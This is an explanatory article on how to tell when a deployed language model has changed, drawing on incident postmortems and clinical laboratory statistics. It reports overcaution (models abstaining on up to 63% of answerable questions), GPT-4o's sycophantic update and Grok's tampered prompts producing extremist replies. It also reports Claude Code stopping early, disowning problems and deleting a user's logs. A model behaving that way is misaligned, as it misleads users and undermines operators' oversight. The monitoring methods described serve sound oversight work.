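# Detecting that a deployed AI model has changed when its normal behavior is already unusual

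## What it means for a deployed model to change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly run on their providers' computers, so a provider can change one at any time without telling anyone. To detect a change, an observer samples the model's answers repeatedly and judges, usually from the answers alone, whether the same system is still producing them. This is harder when the model already has unusual habits, because a habit and a fault can look alike.

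In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, each with an extra option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, even though the correct answer was always listed. If a university ran this model as a science assistant and it declined 70 out of 100 questions this week, whoever monitors it would have to decide whether that is normal for the model or whether something has broken. Compared with ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, which never abstained on the same questions, the model would appear to be malfunctioning even in a normal week.

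### More than the weights

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A deployed model is the weights plus everything else that shapes the answers users get. The operator writes a system prompt, which is placed ahead of the user's message and contains instructions on tone and limits. Other software routes requests to servers, runs tools such as web search, and controls how much of the earlier conversation is sent back to the model. Settings control how randomly the system picks words and how long the model reasons before it answers. The deployed model also includes the hardware it runs on, with its drivers and numerical libraries.

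A deployed model's weights can stay identical while a change to any other part of the system alters its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the coding assistant to a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that capped reply length. Customers who called the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Claude also runs on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that can alter a model's arithmetic.

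Users reach a deployed model through an endpoint, an address where one provider serves one named model. The model behind that name can change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart, under a single API name that the provider can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that such changes matter for oversight because the system in the compliance documents may not be the one that users get.

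In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count any systematic difference in the distribution of answers as a change, whatever its cause. Possible causes include fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves money), an edited system prompt and a different set of GPUs. By this definition, two deployed models are the same if they give every possible answer to every prompt with the same probability. This is the right definition for a stack, because it counts a new line in the system prompt as a change but not a new server that leaves the probabilities the same.

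### Degraded, tampered, drifted

The definition doesn't specify a cause, but the right response depends on it. A model has degraded when a fault or side effect has made it worse, as the caching bug did. It has been tampered with when someone has altered it without authorization. In 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt three times, and its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents. A model has drifted when its behavior has changed gradually without anyone intending it, for instance through a series of small updates that each looked harmless. With an announced upgrade, the provider intends the change and users know the date, so the monitor should retire the old record and start a new one.

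A provider's silent update is hard to classify because it is intended and authorized, yet looks just like a fault from outside. Much of the literature calls it "drift". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses that word for any shift in output that does not come from a weight update visible to the team using the model, including silent updates, changes in the questions users ask, and the loss of quality in very long prompts. *AI Assurance* (2026) also counts silent provider updates as drift, and contrasts them with model retirements, which providers announce.

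A change in users' questions should not count as a change in the deployed model, because the model itself is the same. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct answer option with a wrong one, Astra's abstention rate rose by 11.1 percentage points, although only the questions were different. A monitor that counted refusals in live traffic would have registered this as a change in the model. Probes avoid this error because they are fixed inputs that the monitor sends repeatedly, so any difference in the answers must come from the deployed system.

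### What makes a model recognizable

An idiosyncrasy, or quirk, is a way of behaving that distinguishes a model from other models and persists while the model is unchanged. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinctive models are by training a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They built the classifier on LLM2vec, a network that turns text into numbers, and trained it on 10,000 of each model's answers. On the 1,000 answers per model they held back, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

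Most of the signature is in the choice of words. Accuracy was still 88.9% after punctuation was removed and the words of each answer were put in random order, but it dropped to 39.1% when the letters were scrambled. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Accuracy was 73.1% when every word was blanked out and only the headings, bold type and lists remained. Some of the signature must also lie in content, because accuracy stayed at 91.4% after a different model had paraphrased everything.

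Much of what makes a model's output recognizable seems to come from its training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained one copy of a single base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

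A monitor should not rely too heavily on the 97.1% figure. Among four sizes of the same Qwen2.5 model, the classifier was right only 59.8% of the time (chance is 25%), so a provider's switch to a smaller sibling would be much harder to detect from any single answer. The experiment also compares models with one another rather than tracking any of them over time, so it shows that models differ, which is half of what "quirk" means here, but not how long the differences last.

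### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at $T = 1$ and an 88% chance at $T = 0.5$. Its chance approaches 100% as $T$ approaches 0.

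Identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the answers should in theory be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

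Rounding can make an unchanged model answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition matters: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so other users' traffic slightly changes the scores the model gives to tokens. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it determines which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

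Researchers disagree somewhat about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines considers that kind of explanation incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on one GPU gives bitwise identical results, and attributes the variation to changes in batch size. Its results support this, at least for its own setup. With software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

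Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the top-scoring token. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens. The variation in accuracy is inflated because the contest has only 30 problems; on a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

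Commercial endpoints fluctuate too. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log probabilities of the possible next tokens varied around their averages. Whole answers also vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version, asked again, gave a different answer in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. An alarm triggered by any difference from last week's answers would go off constantly, so the monitor has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

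### Other models, or the model's own past

If the monitor compared those frequencies with other models', it would raise false alarms and miss real faults. In the Arctic test, two of the ChatGPT models almost never abstained, the two Gemini models did so about 6% of the time, and the three Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%. A rule that flags any model far from its peers would flag Astra, at 63.0%, every week of its service, even if Astra never changed. The same rule would miss a fault that raised ChatGPT 5.6 Terra's rate from 0% to 40%, because 40% is ordinary for a Claude model.

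Models also differ widely in how much they hedge outside Arctic science. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the items correctly, but Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models for invented facts and found refusal rates as high as 70%. This spread in the usual levels of different models is called between-model variation. Within-model variation, the spread of one unchanged model's measurements from occasion to occasion, can be far narrower, so a shift that is too small to notice against the differences between models may be clear when compared with the same model's earlier measurements.

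The other candidate is a baseline, the record of the model's own earlier behavior. Against the models' own baselines, Astra declining 63% of answerable questions is unremarkable, but Terra declining 40% is an emergency. A baseline is the better comparison for detecting change, though a model that was already faulty when the record began will always look normal. A baseline also can't show whether declining 63% of answerable questions is acceptable. To judge that, the monitor needs correct answers or other models for comparison.

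### The vocabulary of a test

Even with a good baseline, someone must choose how large a difference should raise an alarm. Statisticians start from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and ask how surprising the new data would be if that were true. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) frame the problem this way in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They aim to limit both false positives, which are alarms when nothing has changed, and false negatives, which are real changes that raise no alarm.

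Suppose the university's monitor draws 100 questions at random each week from a fixed pool, and the healthy model declines 63 on average. If the answers are independent, chance typically moves the count by about five in either direction. A healthy model will trigger an alarm set at 73 or more in about 2% of weeks. The false positive rate chosen as tolerable is called the significance level. If a fault raises the true rate to 75%, the count will reach 73 in about 72% of weeks. This chance of catching a real change is the test's power, and the other 28% are false negatives. Lowering the alarm to 70 raises the power to about 90% and the false positive rate to about 9%. This week's count of 70 is weak evidence of a change, because a healthy model produces a count at least that high about one week in eleven.

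The ROC curve plots detections against false alarms at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, summarizes how well a measurement performs across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty week has a higher count than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Chauvin and colleagues take 0.9 as the mark of good detection in their work on log probabilities. The university's weekly count scores about 0.97, but catching nine in ten faulty weeks still means a false alarm in about one healthy week out of eleven.

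## Real changes in deployed models and how they were noticed

The university can catch a fault with its weekly count because someone decided in advance to count refusals. In April 2025, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, became more flattering. OpenAI had many measurements of the model, but none of flattery.

### GPT-4o and the missing measurement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company started rolling out on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24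 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before launch. Automated evaluations of skills and personality generally looked good, and the safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who received the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who chat with each candidate model before release. Some said the behavior felt slightly off, but they were worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B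 test, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn those ratings, so a flattering model would tend to score well. The testers came closer to a baseline comparison, since they were bothered by a change in how the model sounded. But OpenAI had already shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so some change in tone was normal, and nobody had a figure for how much. Sending the old and new versions a fixed set of prompts that invite flattery would probably have shown the difference before launch. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

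### Claude's three serving faults

In August 2025, faults in the systems that serve Claude degraded the model. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not know when the change had happened, because the faults did not come with a new version.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the trouble to three overlapping bugs. On August 5, routing software began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

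This bug affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the follow-up sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, where a monitor probing the endpoint would almost certainly have missed it.

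The other two bugs began in late August. A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Separately, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. This depended on factors such as the batch size and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that was hiding the bug, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

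Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so Anthropic had to rely on complaints. According to Anthropic's *最近発生した 3 件の問題のポストモーテム* (2025), a Japanese translation of the postmortem, the first reports in early August were hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only when reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two.

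Even then, Anthropic diagnosed the problems in stages. On September 9, its status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs and said that the company was still monitoring reports about another model, Opus 4.1. The postmortem eight days later described three bugs. The one that caused the stray characters had affected Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28. In the September 9 notice, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

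Some of this was detectable without statistics. A Thai character in the middle of an English answer is almost never normal, whatever the model's habits, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised that there seemed to be no unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers write for individual pieces of code. The misrouting was harder to catch because a fault in fewer than one request in a hundred barely changes an average score.

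### Grok's altered instructions

Grok's three incidents on X were much easier to notice. In February 2025, X users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to the public, and found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

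A readable system prompt can make changes easy to detect, but the prompt is only one part of the deployed model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers on the subject remained softer after the instruction was removed. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other hidden control. A change in the posts and articles that Grok draws on could also have had this effect.

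People could notice the May incident without access to Grok's prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made what xAI called an unauthorized modification, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then responded with passages on "white genocide" in South Africa to questions about a baseball player's performance and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, documented the pattern the same day. The behavior stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions about it for more than a day.

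xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed at length, said that the change had circumvented the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that automated systems miss. The statement didn't name anyone, and the phrase "rogue employee" comes from one of Grok's replies to a user. Several earlier replies had claimed that Grok was under instructions to treat the genocide as real. xAI's account fits that claim, but a chatbot can also invent an explanation for its own behavior, so such replies are a reason to inspect the prompt and little more.

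In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code change at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI's staff noticed undesired responses the next morning, and the company disabled the bot after the change had been live for 16 hours. Staff then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered (ablation), and found that the lines responsible had told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

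*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that xAI had edited Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An outside observer would have had reason to suspect this edit too, though xAI's explanation concerns the later code change. Because the two changes were a few days apart, the timing of the posts alone can't show how much each contributed.

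People could tell that Grok's praise for Hitler was wrong without comparing it to a baseline. But Grok is normally cheeky, so if the outdated instructions had only made it somewhat blunter and more inclined to agree with hostile users, people could easily have mistaken the change for its normal persona.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The changes behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 were of this less visible kind. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium, and it explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most of them still kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

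Anthropic introduced the caching bug on March 26. It meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software discarded it again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, since each request had to process text that would normally have come from the cache. Monitoring token use as well as answers might therefore have given a second sign of the change. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

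Anthropic added the instruction to be brief on April 16 to suppress a quirk. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor, and Anthropic believes this verbosity made it smarter on hard problems. The new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. The verbosity was part of what made the model work well, so a monitor that treated shorter answers as a return to normal would have been wrong.

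Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but again found them hard to separate from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' everyday use reproduced the problems at first, and many employees were running a different build from the one customers had.

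Some users doubt that the three changes caused all of the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites a Reddit user who said the brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others complained that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't address the Haiku complaint. One commenter pointed out that a person working interactively notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while an automated pipeline may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

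### One user's own record

The most detailed outside evidence came from a user's logs. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. Claude wrote the audit, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), from Vanik's logs, which contain 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

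The audit's central measurement is how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code first, so a fall in this ratio suggests hastier work. Two related measurements moved in the same direction:

| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
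| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit compares Claude Code with its own past and uses logged actions instead of impressions, but its baseline is weak. Claude had deleted Vanik's detailed January logs. The 72 edits to unread files in the "good" period were 6.2% of all edits in that period, so the period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last period. The ratio was also unstable during the good period, falling from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 5.2 two weeks later, a larger drop than any that followed.

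Vanik also scaled up his work, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project in February to between five and ten or more sessions across ten projects in March. New kinds of task could lower the number of reads per edit even if Claude hadn't changed. After seeing Claude stop early and disown problems, Vanik wrote a script to catch that behavior. The audit reports that the script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the earlier zero may only mean that the behavior wasn't being counted yet.

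Most of the decline came before March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default effort. The caching bug overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the brevity instruction came two weeks after they end. InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes, but only the effort setting changed early enough to have contributed to the figures for March 8 to 23. Something else must explain the drop in mid-February. It could be an ordinary model upgrade, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, or the changes in Vanik's work.

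The suspected cause in the audit was a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% on March 12, and complaints grew over the same week. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display and not how much the model reasoned. The audit's data partly support Cherny. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length correlates with the length of the text at 0.971, so the length of even hidden blocks can be estimated. The estimated median length had already fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February, before any reasoning was hidden.

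The logs are good evidence that Vanik's experience of Claude Code got worse, but they reveal little about the cause. Repeating a few fixed coding tasks every week from January would have removed the largest uncertainty, which is whether the work itself had changed.

### Why some changes lasted hours and others weeks

The confirmed changes with known dates differ enormously in how long they stayed live:

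| Change | Typical symptom | Time live |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | South African politics in unrelated answers | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, brevity instruction | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude, TPU misconfiguration | Stray foreign characters | 8 days |
| Claude Code, caching bug | Forgetfulness | 15 days |
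| Claude, compiler bug | Erratic word choices | Up to 18 days |
| Claude, misrouting | Intermittently worse answers | 30 days |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |

In the shortest incidents, chatbots behaved in public, where reporters could see them, in ways that no properly working chatbot does. In the longest, models became forgetful or wrong more often, which users already tolerated because every model is sometimes like that. Two rows fit this pattern less well. Stray foreign characters are conspicuous, but they appeared only occasionally, and the bug lasted over a week. The brevity instruction had a subtle effect, but Anthropic found it in four days because it was already investigating the other complaints.

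### Complaints without a confirmed change

Users had noticed a real problem in each of these cases, but this list includes only confirmed incidents, so it doesn't show that user complaints are always right.

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, users began to complain that it had been "nerfed", or quietly weakened. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports claims that Chinese-speaking users were worst affected and that many had been switched to weaker models. According to its headline, OpenAI had started fixing the problem, and the evidence it gives is a September 15 update to the ChatGPT and Codex apps that some users said had helped a little. The article quotes no confirmation from OpenAI that Astra had become worse, and 快科技 is guessing when it blames a shortage of computing power.

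Astra was also too new to have much of a baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a staged release, first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users. Those who praised the model at launch and those who complained a few days later may therefore have been largely different people with different tasks, so opinion could have worsened even if the model had not changed.

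Some users tried to test their suspicion with a web page that gave them three challenges to put to Astra and analyzed the answers they pasted back. The page relied on models' tendency to favor particular numbers when asked for random ones, which can reveal which model is answering. This is a sensible way to look for a substituted model, and much better than relying on general dissatisfaction. But 快科技 gives no error rate for the page, so a user who received a "weaker model" verdict could not know how often the real Astra got the same verdict. Close relatives are also the hardest models to tell apart, as Sun and colleagues found with the Qwen family.

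A wave of complaints is weaker evidence of a fault if such waves often occur when nothing is wrong. 快科技 remarks that complaints follow every major release to some extent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they follow 90% of releases with a real fault and 60% of releases without one. A wave of complaints then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.5. Reports carry more weight when they are specific and other people can reproduce them, much as a doctor learns more from a relative who describes what a patient has stopped doing than from one who says the patient seems different. Anthropic says users made the 2026 fixes possible by sending reports through its feedback command or posting reproducible examples online.

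A provider's denial also needs careful reading, because it may cover only part of the deployed model. In 2024, users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. Anthropic replied, in a statement Willison reproduces, that it had found no widespread issues and had changed neither the model nor the inference pipeline, the software that runs it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had denied similar complaints that April, and that some users later said performance had returned to normal. If nothing changed, those users perceived both a decline and a recovery that never happened. The denial is good evidence about the weights and the serving software, but little evidence about system prompts or default settings. The Claude Code faults of 2026 were in a part of the deployed model that the 2024 statement didn't cover.

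Providers sometimes report a problem themselves. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (OpenAI, 2026) about another of its models. The initial notice, posted at 11:02 a.m., described a potential issue affecting three API services and gave no cause. Such a notice is less informative than a postmortem but more useful than a general complaint, because it names a model and a time. Anyone who had been sending 6.1 Sol the same probes every day could compare that morning's answers with the previous week's without waiting for OpenAI to explain.

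## Judging a model against its own record

Anyone who compares a model's answers today with last week's has to decide whether a difference is too large to be ordinary variation. Doctors face the same decision with blood tests. A healthy person's results vary a little from week to week, and healthy people also differ from one another. Laboratory scientists have studied both kinds of variation since the 1960s, and they compare the two to decide whether a doctor should judge a result against the population or against the patient's own earlier results.

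Doctors usually compare a patient's test result with results from the population. A laboratory tests one sample from each of at least 120 healthy people, ranks the results and keeps the central 95%, as Coskun explains in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (2024). This gives the population reference interval, the "normal range" on a lab report. A doctor can use it on a patient's first visit because it requires no earlier results from that patient. But each person in the sample contributes only one result, so the range doesn't show how much any one person's results vary.

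### Three sources of variation

*Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* (Díaz-Garzón Marco, Fernández-Calle and Ricós, 2020) starts from the idea that each person has a set point, a level around which their results fluctuate. Within-person variation is the size of that fluctuation, and between-person variation is how far apart people's set points are. Analytical variation comes from the measurement, because a machine that tests the same tube of blood twice will give two slightly different numbers. Laboratories usually express all three as coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations as percentages of the mean, and write them $CV_I$ (individual), $CV_G$ (group) and $CV_A$ (analytical).

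To estimate these three sources of variation, researchers take samples from a small healthy group at regular intervals and test each sample twice. Differences between the two tests of a sample give the analytical variation, changes from week to week give the within-person variation, and differences between people's averages give the between-person variation. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (Flatland, Baral and Freeman, 2020) cites veterinary guidelines that recommend sampling 10 to 15 animals weekly for at least four to six weeks.

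For language models, within-model and between-model variation correspond to the first two. Analytical variation also has a counterpart, because a monitor that measures how often a model hedges has to estimate the rate by grading a limited number of answers. If the true rate is 38%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, much as in the university's weekly count. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,400 answers.

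### The index of individuality

Whether population ranges work for a given measurement depends on the ratio of the first two kinds of variation, which laboratories call the index of individuality:

$$II = \frac{CV_I}{CV_G}$$

When the index of individuality is below about 0.6, people differ from one another so much more than each person fluctuates that population ranges work poorly, while above 1.4 they work well. Some laboratories add analytical variation to the numerator, and Flatland and colleagues invert the fraction so that a high number means high individuality, so anyone using a published index needs to know which version it is.

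The cutoffs of 0.6 and 1.4 are conventions. If set points and fluctuations both follow bell curves, one person's ordinary results span about half the width of the population range at an index of 0.6 and about four-fifths at 1.4. At 1.4, a result outside the person's own range is therefore usually outside the population's too.

Flatland and colleagues illustrate the two cases with 14 cats followed for six weeks. The cats' average sodium levels were almost identical, between 151.5 and 155 millimoles per liter, so one range suits them all. Their average levels of creatinine, a waste product that vets measure to check the kidneys, ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 milligrams per deciliter. If creatinine rose by half in a cat at the low end, possibly an early sign of kidney disease, it could still be below another healthy cat's average.

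Human tests differ just as widely. In Røys, Viste and colleagues' *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (2025), the volunteers' creatinine varied by 4.4% within a person and 16.0% between people, an index of about 0.28. For the stress hormone cortisol in men, the figures were 15.1% and 11.7%, an index of about 1.3. Language models' refusal rates probably resemble creatinine. Abstention rates in the Arctic test ranged from 0% to 63%, so if one model's rate moves only a few points from week to week, its index is far below 0.6.

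### The reference change value

When the index is low, it makes more sense to ask whether two results from the same patient differ by more than ordinary variation would explain. The threshold for this is the reference change value:

$$RCV = \sqrt{2} \times Z \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both results are uncertain. Let $\mu$ be the patient's set point, $b$ the biological fluctuation on a given day and $a$ the measurement error. The two results are

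$$x_1 = \mu + b_1 + a_1, \qquad x_2 = \mu + b_2 + a_2$$

If the patient hasn't changed, $\mu$ cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the formula works equally well for people with unusual set points. Four random terms remain, $b_2 - b_1 + a_2 - a_1$. The variances of independent terms add even when the terms are subtracted, because an error in either result can widen the gap. The variance of the difference is therefore $2(\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2)$, where $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_A$ are the within-person and analytical standard deviations. Taking its square root produces the $\sqrt{2}$ in the formula. Clinical psychologists' reliable change index uses the same reasoning.

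$Z$ sets the false alarm rate. At 1.96, an unchanged patient shows a rise or fall larger than the threshold 5% of the time, and at 2.58, 1% of the time. If only a rise matters, or only a fall, 1.65 gives a 5% rate.

In *Prediction interval* (2024), Coskun describes a hypothetical patient whose blood glucose rises from 4.22 to 5.11 millimoles per liter overnight. Both results are inside the population range of 3.88 to 5.55, so a doctor using only that range would consider both normal. But the 21% rise exceeds the reference change value of about 12%, calculated from ten of the patient's earlier results.

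### A model that hedges 38% of the time

The same thing can happen with a language model. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that hedging rates across models have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One model averages a steady 38%. Its true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The formula is the same for standard deviations in points as for coefficients of variation.

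The top of the population range is $15 + 1.96 \times 10 = 34.6\%$. A monitor who used this limit would flag the healthy model on about 94% of days and would soon learn to ignore the flags. If a fault then lowered the model's rate to 29%, the flags would stop and the monitor would miss the fault, because 29% is within the population range.

The model's own reference change value is

$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

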